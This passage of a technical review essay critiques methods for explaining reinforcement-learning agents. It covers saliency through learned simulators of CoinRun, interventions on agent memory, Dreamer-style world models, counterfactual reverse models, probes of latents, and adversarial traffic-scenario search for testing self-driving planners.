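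Finally, the team searched for sequences that strongly activate single neurons in the agent's memory, but they could rarely tell what these neurons encode. They then looked for directions, meaning combinations of neurons that tend to be active together, and found that sequences optimized for a direction looked more meaningful. The draft is vague about how they chose the directions. It describes principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the memory varies most, but then refers to "ICs", presumably from a different technique, independent component analysis. It also has the placeholder "XYZ" where it should name what the directions represent. Later passages treat some directions as representing buzzsaws, boxes, chasms and chasms with an island, but give no evidence for these labels.

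### Tracing a jump back to a buzzsaw

In the draft's main example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the 20th step. The team computed the gradient of the jump with respect to earlier frames and to directions in the agent's memory. The saliency map highlighted the buzzsaw just before the jump, and the buzzsaw direction also contributed to jumping.

The map highlights the buzzsaw, as one would hope, but this doesn't show the advantage of differentiating through the simulator. The buzzsaw was on the screen right before the agent jumped, so an ordinary saliency map of that frame should highlight it too. The team could have shown what the simulator adds by computing the map twice, once with all paths and once with a stop-gradient that blocks the paths through the simulator, but the draft doesn't include this comparison. Any earlier event that appeared only in the first map would have influenced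 the jump through its effect on the simulated world.

The contribution of a memory direction also needs careful reading. The team measured how well the gradient of the action lines up with the direction, which says how much the action's score would change if the memory moved a little that way. It doesn't say whether the buzzsaw moved the memory that way. For perpendicular directions *u*ᵢ of length 1 that together cover the whole memory, the effect of a frame *o* on an action score ℓ by way of the memory *m* is

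Σᵢ (∂ℓ/∂*m* · *u*ᵢ) × ∂(*u*ᵢ · *m*)/∂*o*

Each term multiplies the change in score per unit along a direction by how far the memory moves along it, and the alignment measures only the first factor. Suppose one unit along the buzzsaw direction raises the score for jumping by 2, and one unit along a platform direction raises it by 1. If the sight of a buzzsaw moves the memory by 0.1 along the buzzsaw direction and 0.5 along the platform direction, the score rises by 0.2 through the first and 0.5 through the second. Ranking the directions by alignment would put the buzzsaw direction first, although the platform direction contributes more.

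To explain a behavior that lasts many steps, the team proposed averaging the simulator's activity and the agent's action scores over many instances of the behavior to form a template. A pixel or memory direction "caused" the behavior to the extent that it brought the sequence closer to this template. Since the template includes the state of the simulated world, a feature can score highly by making either the scene or the agent's actions more typical. Separate scores for the two would be easier to interpret. The draft also leaves blank its intended example, jumping onto an island in a chasm.

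### Does a gradient in the copy show causation?

The team claims that demonstrating causation in neuroscience usually takes difficult experiments, but that "it is easy" in their generative model because saliency maps reveal how much one thing causes another.

Two things can be correlated in recordings because an unmeasured third thing causes both. The neural copy of CoinRun computes every number from known inputs by a known calculation, so a derivative inside it can't come from a hidden common cause. The derivative shows how a very small change actually affects the copy, but not how removing the buzzsaw would affect the real game.

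The meaning of a gradient also depends on what is being changed. The decoder outlined above sends the frame to the agent but not back into the simulator, so a gradient with respect to a buzzsaw's pixels describes what would happen if the agent saw the buzzsaw a little less clearly while the buzzsaw itself stayed in place. A gradient with respect to the simulator's memory describes a change to the buzzsaw itself, which would carry over into all later frames. The draft's saliency maps are mostly of the first type, though the team mentions the second as a possibility. An analyst needs the second type to find out whether the agent jumped because the buzzsaw was there, rather than because it saw the buzzsaw in one particular frame.

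Gradients that pass through the agent's actions raise a more technical problem. Suppose the agent gives "jump" a probability of 60% and "right" 40%, and a slightly fainter buzzsaw would lower the first to 59%. Since the agent in the copy takes the most likely action, it still jumps, the rest of the sequence stays the same, and the true derivative is zero. Backpropagation can give a nonzero derivative only if the analyst replaces the choice of button with something smooth. The team mentions passing gradients through the sampling of actions but doesn't explain how. A common method generates the sequence with the chosen action but computes gradients as if the agent had passed its probabilities to the simulator. The gradient then describes the effect of pressing "jump" slightly less and "right" slightly more at the same moment. If the simulator was trained only on whole button presses, its training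 didn't determine how it should respond to that mixture.

This matters because the paths through actions are the reason for building the copy. They are what the method adds to an ordinary saliency map, and they are also the part that requires the substitute.

### Swapping a buzzsaw for a box

The team didn't rely on gradients alone. They also changed the agent's memory and checked whether its behavior changed as they predicted. Whenever the hidden state was about to move in the buzzsaw direction, they moved it in the box direction instead. If *u* and *v* are the buzzsaw and box directions, each of length 1, and Δ*m* is the change that the agent would have made to its memory, this amounts to

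Δ*m*′ = Δ*m* + (Δ*m* · *u*)(*v* − *u*)

An agent that mistakes buzzsaws for boxes should try to land on them, and *Saliency as causality* reports that the agent jumped onto buzzsaws "much more often". This intervention is stronger evidence than the saliency maps because it acts on the actual policy and tests a prediction specific enough to be proven wrong.

The draft gives no rates for either condition, so readers can't tell how often "much more often" is. It also lacks a control. Any large disturbance of an agent's memory may make it clumsy, and a clumsy agent dies more often from all causes. Swapping two unrelated directions would show how much of the effect is due to clumsiness. Swapping boxes for buzzsaws would be even more informative, because the agent should then start avoiding boxes, which clumsiness wouldn't explain.

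The team's explanation for a second swap doesn't fit the change they describe. They replaced the direction for a chasm containing an island with the direction for a plain chasm, and the agent died in chasms much more often. They say one would expect this if the agent thought it would land on an island. But by the logic of the first swap, this change should make an agent that sees an island behave as if there were none. Only the reverse swap should make it expect an island that isn't there. Either the draft states the swap backwards or the result needs another explanation.

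The draft describes the outcomes of both swaps in terms of "samples", its usual word for the simulator's output, and reports no test in the real game. In the copy, the simulator determines what happens when the character touches a buzzsaw. A competent agent rarely touches one, so if the simulator was trained mainly on competent play, it had few examples to learn from. The swap changes only the agent's memory and needs no gradients, so the modified agent could easily have been tested on thousands of ordinary levels in CoinRun itself.

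### Edits that Hilton and colleagues tested in the game

Hilton and colleagues ran this kind of test on their CoinRun agent without building a simulator or computing gradients through the game. The agent had no memory and saw one frame at a time, with its speed drawn in a corner of the image.

They applied integrated gradients to one of the agent's middle layers to measure how much each part of it contributed to the estimated chance of success. They then grouped these contributions into a few directions, and looked at the frames that activated each direction most. Some directions clearly corresponded to objects, such as buzzsaws, coins or enemies moving left. To make the agent blind to one of these objects, they removed its direction *v* from everything the next layer receives, by multiplying that layer's weights by

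*P* = *I* − *vv*ᵀ/‖*v*‖²

where *I* is the matrix that changes nothing. Each agent then played 10,000 levels of the game, and the researchers recorded what it collided with when it failed. The last row of the table shows the unedited agent in a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
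| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The first edit made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and left the other failures almost unchanged, so the agent playing worse overall can't explain the increase. The second edit was less precise. It also made collisions with enemies moving right about eight times as common, perhaps partly because enemies can turn around.

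The last row shows that the edited agent was not completely blind to buzzsaws. If it had been, it should have failed about as often as the original agent did when the buzzsaws were invisible. It failed far less often, so it must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the direction the researchers had found. Repeating the procedure never brought the blindness above about 50% without damaging other abilities. The researchers could have made a similar comparison in the CoinRun copy, but when the buzzsaws and the deaths are both simulated, a lower failure rate than expected might come from the simulator instead of the agent.

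However, Hilton and colleagues could not trace causes through time. In one failure they studied, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in the air. The agent drifted too far to the right and could no longer avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. A saliency map of the final frame would show the buzzsaw but not the enemy that had hidden it. The researchers found the explanation by stepping through the run. A reliable closed-loop gradient could have directed them to the moment when the enemy blocked the view, although an object the agent didn't see would still be hard to represent on a map of visible pixels.

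Hilton and colleagues also found that their success depended on how they trained the agent. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged how many of each agent's features made sense. The ratings ranged from 4% to 53% with 100 levels, and from 70% to 96% with 100,000. Agents trained on few levels also completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on the most. Hilton and colleagues suggest that varied training leads to interpretable features, but they call the idea "highly unproven", partly because the two researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. If the idea is right, a better simulator would not make a poorly generalizing agent much easier to understand, because its features would still be hard to interpret.

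### When the environment serves as memory

The argument for differentiating through the world is based on the idea that agents store information there. Neither the slides nor the draft shows the CoinRun agent doing this, and the team had no way to measure how much an agent relies on information stored in the world. Martin and colleagues have since proposed a definition that makes this reliance measurable.

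They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made some particular, different observation earlier. In their example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she later sees the folded corner, she knows that she must have seen the page unfolded before, so she doesn't need to remember it. They prove that any history *H* containing an artifact has a version *H*′ with one observation fewer that is just as good for predicting the next observation *O*:

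*I*(*O*; *H*) = *I*(*O*; *H*′)

*I* stands for mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The theorem holds because the artifact already implies the dropped observation. The theorem is about the length of a history, not the size of the network an agent needs, so experiments have to establish the connection between the two.

To establish that connection, they compare an environment with a copy in which added noise makes the artifacts unreliable. An agent externalizes memory if it performs worse in the noisy copy and would need a larger network to perform as well as it did in the original. The extra size it needs is an upper limit on how much memory the environment was supplying.

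The definition is narrower than what the CoinRun team had in mind. It requires certainty about the past, while a scuffed floor or an open door usually only makes some past event more likely. It also covers only past observations, not past actions. A lit room can be an artifact of the earlier dark room, but not of the agent pressing the switch, which is the fact an explanation needs. Martin and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions and expect that adding actions would be straightforward.

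They also tried markings on the ground other than the shortest path to the goal, using simple linear agents and small neural networks and averaging over 30 runs. The table counts the cases in which an agent that saw the markings did significantly better than a larger agent that didn't.

| Marking | Linear agents | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Path slightly longer than necessary | 3 | 2 |
| Path that heads for the goal, then veers off | 2 | 0 |
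| Random path | 2 | 1 |
| Geometric landmarks | 1 | 2 |

Random paths and landmarks don't lead to the goal, so the agents were not simply following a line. They may have used the markings to tell one place from another. That reduces the memory they need, but the experimenters had put the markings there, and they held no record of what the agent did. An experiment in which the agent leaves a gradually fading trail is more relevant to explaining an agent's actions, but the evidence from it is weaker. The effect was significant for only one network size, with 256 weights per action, and the researchers tested only linear agents because the usual training method for the neural networks failed in a changing environment.

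There was some empirical evidence of agents using their environment as memory before Martin and colleagues' work, though they describe it as absent. Chandrasekharan and Stewart (2004) trained agents that could only react to what was in front of them, some by simulated evolution and some by reinforcement learning. Both kinds learned to add structures to their world that made their task easier. Like the agent with the light switch, they wrote to the environment as well as reading from it.

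Both lines of work train many agents to measure what agents in general gain from traces in the world. They don't identify which trace led a particular agent to a particular action, as the CoinRun team wanted to do with its gradients. The two approaches could be combined. The team hoped that future agents would have their own world models, so that an external simulator would only have to correct the errors in those models and represent the parts of the environment that the agent uses as memory. One could identify those parts by erasing a suspected trace from the real environment and checking whether the agent's performance drops.

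## Agents trained inside their own world models

Chiswick and colleagues had to build a simulator of CoinRun because their agent had no world model of its own. Many newer agents, such as Dreamer, have one. An analyst can reuse this model to explain the agent, and the explanations may seem more faithful than those from a separate simulator because the agent learned from the same model. How faithful they are depends on how the model's errors affect the agent's behavior.

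### How a Dreamer agent learns

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which consists of three networks that train together. The world model predicts what will happen, the critic estimates how much reward will follow, and the actor, or policy, chooses actions. The agent plays in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards. The world model learns from these recordings to compress each image into a latent *z*ₜ, and to predict that latent from *h*ₜ, a running memory of earlier latents and actions. It also learns to predict the reward and reconstruct the image.

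The policy then practices without the real environment. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy and the world model produce an "imagined" rollout of up to 16 steps. It contains no images, because the policy reads *h*ₜ and *z*ₜ directly. The critic's estimate stands in for any reward beyond the last step. Apart from a scaling factor and a bonus for varied behavior, each update moves the policy's weights θ in the direction

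Σₜ (*R*ₜ − *v*ₜ) ∇θ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

Here *R*ₜ is the estimated reward from step *t* onward and *v*ₜ is the critic's prediction of it. An action becomes more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted. The updated policy then runs in the real environment again, the new recordings improve the world model, and the cycle repeats.

When an agent trains inside its own world model, the model helps shape its behavior. If the model wrongly predicts that the agent can pass through walls, the agent will practice walking into them until new recordings correct the model.

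When Hafner and colleagues' agent acts in the real environment, it draws each action directly from the policy's probabilities, without imagining what will follow. The encoder and the memory still run, because the policy reads their output, but the predictions of the next latent, the reward and the image have no effect on the action. An error in the encoder or memory can therefore distort the policy's current input, while an error in the predictions can only have distorted its earlier training.

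The update uses the outcomes of the rollout but never differentiates the world model's predictions. Wrong predictions can therefore mislead the policy during training, but wrong derivatives can do so only to the extent that they show up in the sampled outcomes. An analyst who computes closed-loop gradients through this model is using derivatives that the policy's training didn't use. The latents are also random draws from discrete codes, so the gradient needs the same kind of substitute as the CoinRun agent's button presses, but for the state as well as the action.

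### Which of the model's errors shaped the policy?

Errors in a world model can shape a policy. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained world models on a fixed set of Pong recordings, froze them, and trained a new policy inside each one. They trained some of the world models with an extra penalty for drawing the ball incorrectly. The new policies then played the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21. The penalty raised the average score from −19.2 to −13.4 with DreamerV3's world model, and from −9.6 to −1.0 with DIAMOND's, which generates images. The policies were all trained the same way, so the difference came from the world models.

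There is a theoretical limit on how much such errors can matter. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, bound the gap between a policy's total reward *J* in the real environment and its total reward *Ĵ* in the world model:

|*J* − *Ĵ*| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn × γ*L*ᵣ(1 + *L*_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ*L*_f(1 + *L*_π))]

The two ε are the largest errors in the predicted reward and the predicted next state. The factor γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. Each *L* is the largest change in the reward, the policy or the next state per unit of change in its input. If both errors are small enough, the policy earns almost the same reward in the model as in reality.

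But the bound holds only if γ*L*_f(1 + *L*_π) is below 1. In the earlier worked example of a self-correcting agent, *L*_f is 1.2 and *L*_π is 1. With Dreamer's γ of 0.997, the product is about 2.4, so the bound doesn't apply even to that simple, stable system. The bound leaves out the agent's ability to cancel a disturbance by reacting to it. Timor and colleagues tested 525 small systems that met the condition, and at the median the bound was about 65 times the actual gap. For a realistic agent, one has to measure the effect.

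Lu and colleagues took five complete agents that had learned in the usual way, froze each one's final world model, and trained a new policy from scratch inside it, using the agent's own training method. In Pong, DreamerV3's original policy scored −5.5 and its new one −20.9. STORM's original policy scored 18.7 and its new one −21, the worst possible score. For the four agents tested across 26 Atari games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 22 to 26 games, depending on the agent. The researchers trained each agent only once per game, but the pattern is too consistent to be chance.

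The original policies must therefore have learned something that can't be learned from the final models alone. This is probably because a policy learns from a succession of world models, each an update of the last. The final model may no longer have the error that caused a bad habit, and it may have errors that the policy never trained with. Lu and colleagues suspect that constant updating keeps the model accurate around the current policy's behavior. When they froze the model partway through training and kept training the policy, DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but another agent, Simulus, did not. To explain a habit by an error in the world model, an analyst would need saved copies of the model from when the habit formed.

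This problem should be smaller when the world model is trained before the policy. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learns its world model from videos and recorded actions, then trains its policy inside that model. The model an analyst inspects is then probably much closer to the one the policy learned from.

The final models produced consistent rollouts under the agent's own policy, but under a policy trained elsewhere, balls disappeared or changed direction for no reason. This failure is particularly bad for explanations, because asking what would have happened if the agent had acted differently also departs from the agent's usual behavior and may run into the same errors.

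Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, found successful agents with inaccurate models in much simpler tasks. They gave each model a recorded sequence of actions, had it predict the latents without further observations, and compared its predictions with the latents its encoder produced from the actual observations. In a task where a cart must swing up a pole, DreamerV3's predictions ten steps ahead captured 95% of the variation in the latents when the agent received the exact state, but only 64% when it received images.

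They also tested TD-MPC2, which, unlike Dreamer, plans with its world model while acting. When it learned from images, the corresponding figure was only 30%, yet it could still solve the task. The researchers then removed its learned policy and its reward and value estimates, and planned with the predicted latents alone. Its score on this task dropped sharply, so the removed parts had been compensating for the poor predictions. An explanation based only on the predicted latents would leave out that compensation.

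### Imagined futures as explanations

The simplest use of an internal model is to show people a rollout. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations* (Wenninghoff, 2024) describes a prototype built on DreamerV3. When a user asks about an action, the policy and the world model continue from that moment, and the decoder turns the latents into a short video of where the agent is heading. The images are small and blurry, and the imagined world doesn't persist, so if the agent walks in a circle, the place it returns to may look different. Wenninghoff planned user studies but had not yet run them.

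He presents such a film as the agent's plan. This is misleading for a Dreamer agent, which made no plan when it acted. The film is a forecast of what the policy would do if the world behaved as the model predicts, and it may run far beyond the 16 steps the policy was trained on. It can still be useful, for instance to a developer checking whether the policy is heading for the intended goal, but if the model is wrong, the film may show a success that never happens.

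*Interpretable World Model Imaginations as Deep Reinforcement Learning Explanation* (Wenninghoff and Schwammberger, 2025) compares the imagined rollout with what actually happens, step by step, to determine whether a failure came from the world model, the critic's value estimate or the predicted reward. Suppose a robot drives into a glass door. The world model was wrong if it predicted free passage, and the critic was wrong if it assigned the situation a high value even though the world model predicted the collision.

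This comparison is better than an unchecked film because it includes real events. It doesn't show why a Dreamer-style robot drove into the door, though, because the policy didn't receive the prediction of free passage as an input. To find out whether that error had shaped the policy, one would have to correct the error and retrain the policy, as Lu and colleagues did with the Pong ball.

### Predicting backward from the preferred action

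In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) present a method for people who can't retrain an agent but can change its surroundings. When a household robot does the wrong thing, the method shows the user how the world would have had to look for the robot to do the right thing. They argue that a model trained alongside the policy can reveal the agent's expectations far better than an external model could.

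The user names the action that the agent should have taken, and DreamerV3's ordinary world model predicts the state that would have followed. A second network, the reverse world model, then predicts an earlier state from that state and action, and a decoder turns it into an image. Singh and colleagues train the reverse model on the agent's recordings in reverse order, pairing each image with the action that led to it and leaving out the rewards. The reverse model predicts the earlier state directly, replacing the gradient searches that Rupprecht and Olson used.

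However, the policy plays no part in that answer. The training loss rewards an accurate picture of the earlier state and never checks what the policy would do there. There is only an indirect connection, through the recordings. A reverse model that fits them perfectly assigns an earlier state *s* the probability

*p*(*s* | *s*′, *a*) ∝ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × π̄(*a* | *s*) × *d*(*s*)

where *s*′ is the later state, *d*(*s*) is how often *s* occurs in the recordings, and π̄ is how often the agent took action *a* there. The middle factor favors states in which the agent took the desired action. But it averages over every version of the policy that contributed recordings, including early ones that acted almost at random.

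The connection disappears if only one earlier state is possible. For example, a robot stands two squares to the left of a stove and walks left, although the user wanted it to walk right. The ordinary model predicts that a step to the right would have put the robot one square from the stove. A perfect reverse model takes that predicted state and gives the state before the step, with the robot two squares away. This is where the robot stood when it walked left, so the "explanation" shows the situation in which it made the wrong choice.

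The method starts by predicting forward from the agent's actual state, so that state is always one of the possible answers. If both models were perfect, the method would often show the user nothing new. It is useful only when the models redraw the scene to resemble their training data.

### What the coffee study measured

Singh and colleagues tested the method in a fictional kitchen where a robot makes coffee from ingredients such as lava or milk straight from a cow. They trained four agents, each in an unchanging environment, and overfitted them so that small changes would make them fail. They then changed the environments. The 70 participants watched a video of each failure, saw four snapshots from it, and had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. For 37 of the participants, each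 snapshot came with a generated image of what the agent had supposedly expected. The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Change to the environment | With generated images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.03% | 3.03% |
| Essential object moved | 86.49% | 33.33% |
| Essential object obstructed | 62.16% | 27.27% |
| Essential object removed | 83.78% | 42.42% |
| All four | 64.86% | 26.52% |

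The images helped people find the change, and the differences are large and statistically significant in every scenario. Participants with the images also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower mental workload, and they took no longer to answer.

The overfitting probably explains why. The reverse model had trained only on the intact environment, so it would tend to draw that environment even when an object was missing. Participants could then compare two pictures and spot the difference, while the control group saw only the tampered environment. A recorded image of the intact environment, taken from the same position, might have helped just as much. Olson's user study included a comparison of this kind, but Singh's did not.

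If an agent had trained in thousands of different kitchens, the reverse model would have no single normal layout to draw. One would then need to know whether the pictured change would make the policy act differently. The obvious test is to give the generated image to the policy and see which action it chooses, a test that most of Olson's frames failed. Singh and colleagues report no such test, and they acknowledge that they didn't study whether people can correct an agent by changing its environment. In their kitchens, correcting the agent this way would have been too easy, because putting the object back restores the conditions in which the agent trained.

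The higher trust is hard to interpret. Every agent in the study performed badly, so more trust in the agents would be a bad result. But at least one trust-survey question was about "the tool", which participants may have taken to mean the report with the images, and that report did deserve their trust in these four scenarios.

### When the policy shapes the world model

In Dreamer, the policy influences the world model mainly by determining which situations are recorded. *Policy-shaped prediction* (Hutson, Kauvar and Haber, 2024) adds a direct influence by using the policy's gradients to decide which parts of an image the world model must get right.

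DreamerV3's performance depends mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, as Hafner and colleagues found when they removed parts of its training signal, but a model that tries to reconstruct everything can waste capacity on useless detail. Hutson and colleagues wanted to solve this problem, and to demonstrate it they placed simulated animals in front of a grid of 256 colored squares. The grid showed one of 2,500 patterns, determined by the time and the agent's previous action, so a world model could learn to predict it perfectly but gained nothing by doing so. DreamerV3 reconstructed the squares accurately but failed to reconstruct the animal. When the patterns changed at random, leaving nothing to memorize, it learned an effective policy.

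Their method computes how strongly the policy's action responds to each pixel. Such gradients are noisy, so an image-segmentation network first divides the picture into objects, and all pixels of an object *S* receive the average:

*W* = (1/|*S*|) Σ_{*j* ∈ *S*} |∂*a*/∂*x*ⱼ|

where *a* is the sum of the components of the action. After rescaling the weights to average 1 over the image, they multiply each pixel's reconstruction error by 0.9*W* + 0.1. A separate penalty discourages the encoder from storing the previous action, which the world model already receives. The table shows average scores over three runs. DrQv2 is an agent without a world model.

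| Agent | Cheetah, plain background | Cheetah, predictable distraction | Hopper, plain background | Hopper, predictable distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 521 | 158 | 867 | 5 |
| Policy-Shaped Prediction | 712 | 383 | 866 | 129 |
| DrQv2 | 736 | 565 | 753 | 210 |

The new method clearly improves on DreamerV3 against a background of distracting squares, although only one of the three hopper runs succeeded there. It is less clear how much the policy's gradients contribute. The penalty alone raised the cheetah's score from 158 to 324, while the object-averaged weights alone raised it only to 231. Weights with neither the averaging nor the penalty raised it to 379 but lowered the score on the plain background to 418.

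Adding up the components of the action can also hide important pixels. If a pixel makes one joint push harder and another push less hard by the same amount, the two effects cancel and the pixel's attribution is zero, even though it changes how the animal moves.

The weights can be extremely uneven. Suppose the cheetah covers 5% of the image and the policy responds to nothing else. Each cheetah pixel then has a weight of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 = 18.1, and each background pixel 0.1, so an error in the cheetah counts 181 times as much. This is desirable if the background is useless. But if the policy wrongly ignores an obstacle, the world model is also barely penalized for drawing the obstacle incorrectly.

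That makes later explanations circular. An analyst who finds that the model's rollouts contain a sharp cheetah and no obstacle can't treat this as independent evidence of what matters to the agent, because the policy's gradients decided what the model would learn. The same circularity in Rupprecht's generator affected only the explanation, but here it can also affect the agent. If the obstacle is missing from the imagined rollouts, the policy can't learn to avoid it by practicing in them, and its gradients will keep giving the obstacle a low weight. Hutson and colleagues describe a related "chicken-and-egg" problem, in which a bad policy and a bad world model keep each other from improving. The constant 0.1 is meant to prevent this, and their tests suggest it helps.

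An analyst could avoid the circularity by training an external world model on the same recordings, with all the data weighted equally. If the external model reconstructs an obstacle that the internal model leaves out, the obstacle was in the recordings and the agent's training failed to capture it.

### Reading a world model's latents

Researchers can also look for such omissions in the world model's internal activity. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) trained linear probes on DIAMOND and IRIS. Linear probes are simple formulas that estimate a known quantity from a network's activity. IRIS divides each frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts them with a transformer. The table shows the best probes' scores in Breakout. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average.

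| Source | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The paddle and score results show little, because a probe can read both directly from the pixels. The ball's position is more informative, and both models make it much easier to read, though the vertical estimate remains imprecise. In Pong, the probes recovered the ball's position almost perfectly.

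A world model can encode where the ball is and still mispredict where it will go. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added noise only to the transitions of an exact simulator, probes still recovered every state perfectly, but an agent planning with the simulator earned less and less reward. DIAMOND may be a practical example. Its world model encodes the Pong ball almost perfectly in Zhang's test, but a new policy that Lu and colleagues trained inside a frozen DIAMOND model scored −9.6 in the actual game, compared with 19.7 for the original policy.

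Zhang also shifted IRIS's activity along the direction a probe had found for the ball or the paddle. Larger shifts changed the predicted tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these directions. This evidence is weak, because larger shifts along almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. It would help to compare these directions with random ones and to check that a shift to the left moves the predicted ball further left.

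Even then, the test would be of the world model, not the agent. DIAMOND's policy receives images, so its world model's internal activity has no effect on what the trained policy does in the real game. A Dreamer policy takes its world model's latents as input, so one could shift the latent along the direction that represents the ball during a real game of Pong and see whether the agent moves its paddle to match.

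## Driving planners and learned models of traffic

A Dreamer agent comes with a differentiable world model and a differentiable policy, but a self-driving car's planner, the software that chooses the car's path, often comes with neither. Many planners consist of hand-written rules, and the results of their decisions depend on other drivers. An analyst who wants gradients therefore has to approximate the traffic, the planner or both.

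In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) approximated both. Their method, STRIVE, takes a few seconds of recorded traffic and changes how the vehicles move until a given planner crashes. Ideally, the resulting scene could happen on a real road, and a better planner would have avoided the crash.

### A latent for every vehicle

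STRIVE's traffic model is a variational autoencoder that takes a map and two seconds of past motion and generates the next six seconds for all vehicles. Each vehicle has its own latent of 32 numbers, which determines what it does in that time, such as turning or braking. At each time step, the decoder combines information about all the vehicles and outputs an acceleration and a change in turning rate for each one. The kinematic bicycle model, a standard formula for how cars move, converts these into positions, so even an off-distribution latent produces motion that a car could physically make.

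Another network, the prior, estimates which latents are likely given the map and past motion. Rempe and colleagues trained the model on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore.

### Searching for a crash

Let *y*ᵢₜ be the position of vehicle *i* at time *t*, and *ŷ*ₜ the approximate position of the planner's car. The search changes the latents by gradient descent to minimize

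Σᵢₜ δᵢₜ ‖*y*ᵢₜ − *ŷ*ₜ‖²,  with δᵢₜ = exp(−‖*y*ᵢₜ − *ŷ*ₜ‖) / Σⱼₛ exp(−‖*y*ⱼₛ − *ŷ*ₛ‖)

The weights δ add up to 1 and are largest where a vehicle comes closest to the planner's car. A vehicle 2 meters away has about 20 times the weight of one 5 meters away, so the search concentrates on one likely collision instead of steering every vehicle into the planner's car at once. When Rempe and colleagues removed these weights from a simplified version of the objective, the crash rate rose from 30.5% to 45.9%, but the share of crashes that the planner could have avoided fell from 76.1% to 58.1%.

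Further terms penalize unlikely latents, latents far from those of the recorded scene, and collisions that don't involve the planner. The penalty on unlikely latents is up to 200 times weaker for the likely attacker than for distant vehicles, because the recordings contain no collisions and a vehicle that kept strictly to the prior could hardly cause one. The same gap in the data kept Rupprecht's generator from showing a car about to hit a pedestrian. The weaker penalty means that the prior does least to keep the behavior of the likely attacker, the most important vehicle, plausible.

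### A planner without gradients

STRIVE can run the planner but can't compute gradients through it, so it represents the planner as one more vehicle in the traffic model, with its own latent. At each step of the search, the real planner drives through the current traffic. STRIVE then adjusts the planner's latent so that the decoded path matches the path the planner took, and adjusts the other vehicles' latents to steer them toward a collision with the decoded path.

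The decoded vehicle is a stand-in policy, a differentiable copy used when gradients can't pass through the real policy. By the end of the search, its position differed from the real planner's by an average of 1.23 meters, and the car is about 4 meters long. Estimating gradients by repeatedly running the real planner with small changes was about 40 times slower than using the stand-in.

The stand-in matches the planner's path, but it may not respond as the planner would if another vehicle came closer. Its response comes from the decoder, which learned from human drivers, so the factor *K* in the closed-loop gradient describes a typical driver in the recordings. The real planner runs again at every step, so a wrong *K* mostly makes the search less efficient. But an analyst who read attributions from these gradients would mistake the typical driver's responses for the planner's.

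A gradient-based search for crashes can succeed even if the gradient ignores how the planner reacts. In *KING*, Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022) attacked a planner in the driving simulator CARLA. Because the planner was differentiable, they could compare gradients with and without the paths through it. With equal computing time, the gradient without those paths found crashes in 82.5% of scenes and the full gradient in 75.8%, mainly because each step took 1.9 seconds without the paths and 3.3 seconds with them. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that the gradient reflects the planner's reactions. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the omitted paths matter more for planners that are harder to crash.

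### Could the planner have avoided it?

If several cars box in the planner's car and hit it, we learn nothing about the planner from the crash. STRIVE therefore runs a second search for a likely path without a collision by changing the planner's latent. The other vehicles in the traffic model would react to the new path, so the search also adjusts their latents to keep them on the paths they took in the crash. If the search finds no safe path, STRIVE discards the scene.

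The researchers tested a rule-based planner and a "replay" planner that repeats the recorded human path. They started from about 500 scenes that a filter had picked as promising.

| Planner | Crashes in recorded scenes | Crashes after the search | Share of these judged avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 1.2% | 27.4% | 86.8% |
| Replay | 0% | 43.7% | 82.4% |

Rempe and colleagues checked the second search by trying many settings of the rule-based planner in the scenes that the search had sorted into "avoidable" and "unavoidable". On average, 29.8% of settings avoided the crash in "avoidable" scenes and 11.8% in "unavoidable" ones. The sorting is therefore informative but imperfect, since no setting could avoid a truly unavoidable crash.

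It also makes the opposite mistake, because the second search has access to the entire future. In one scene, its solution was to stay out of the roundabout where the crash would later happen. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a stricter standard in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*. They blame the planner only if a "careful and competent driver", a reference model based on a United Nations regulation, would have avoided the crash by braking after a realistic delay. STRIVE's crashes rarely passed this test under any of three reference models. However, Xiao and colleagues tested a different planner, and a reference driver that can only brake cannot avoid some crashes that swerving would prevent.

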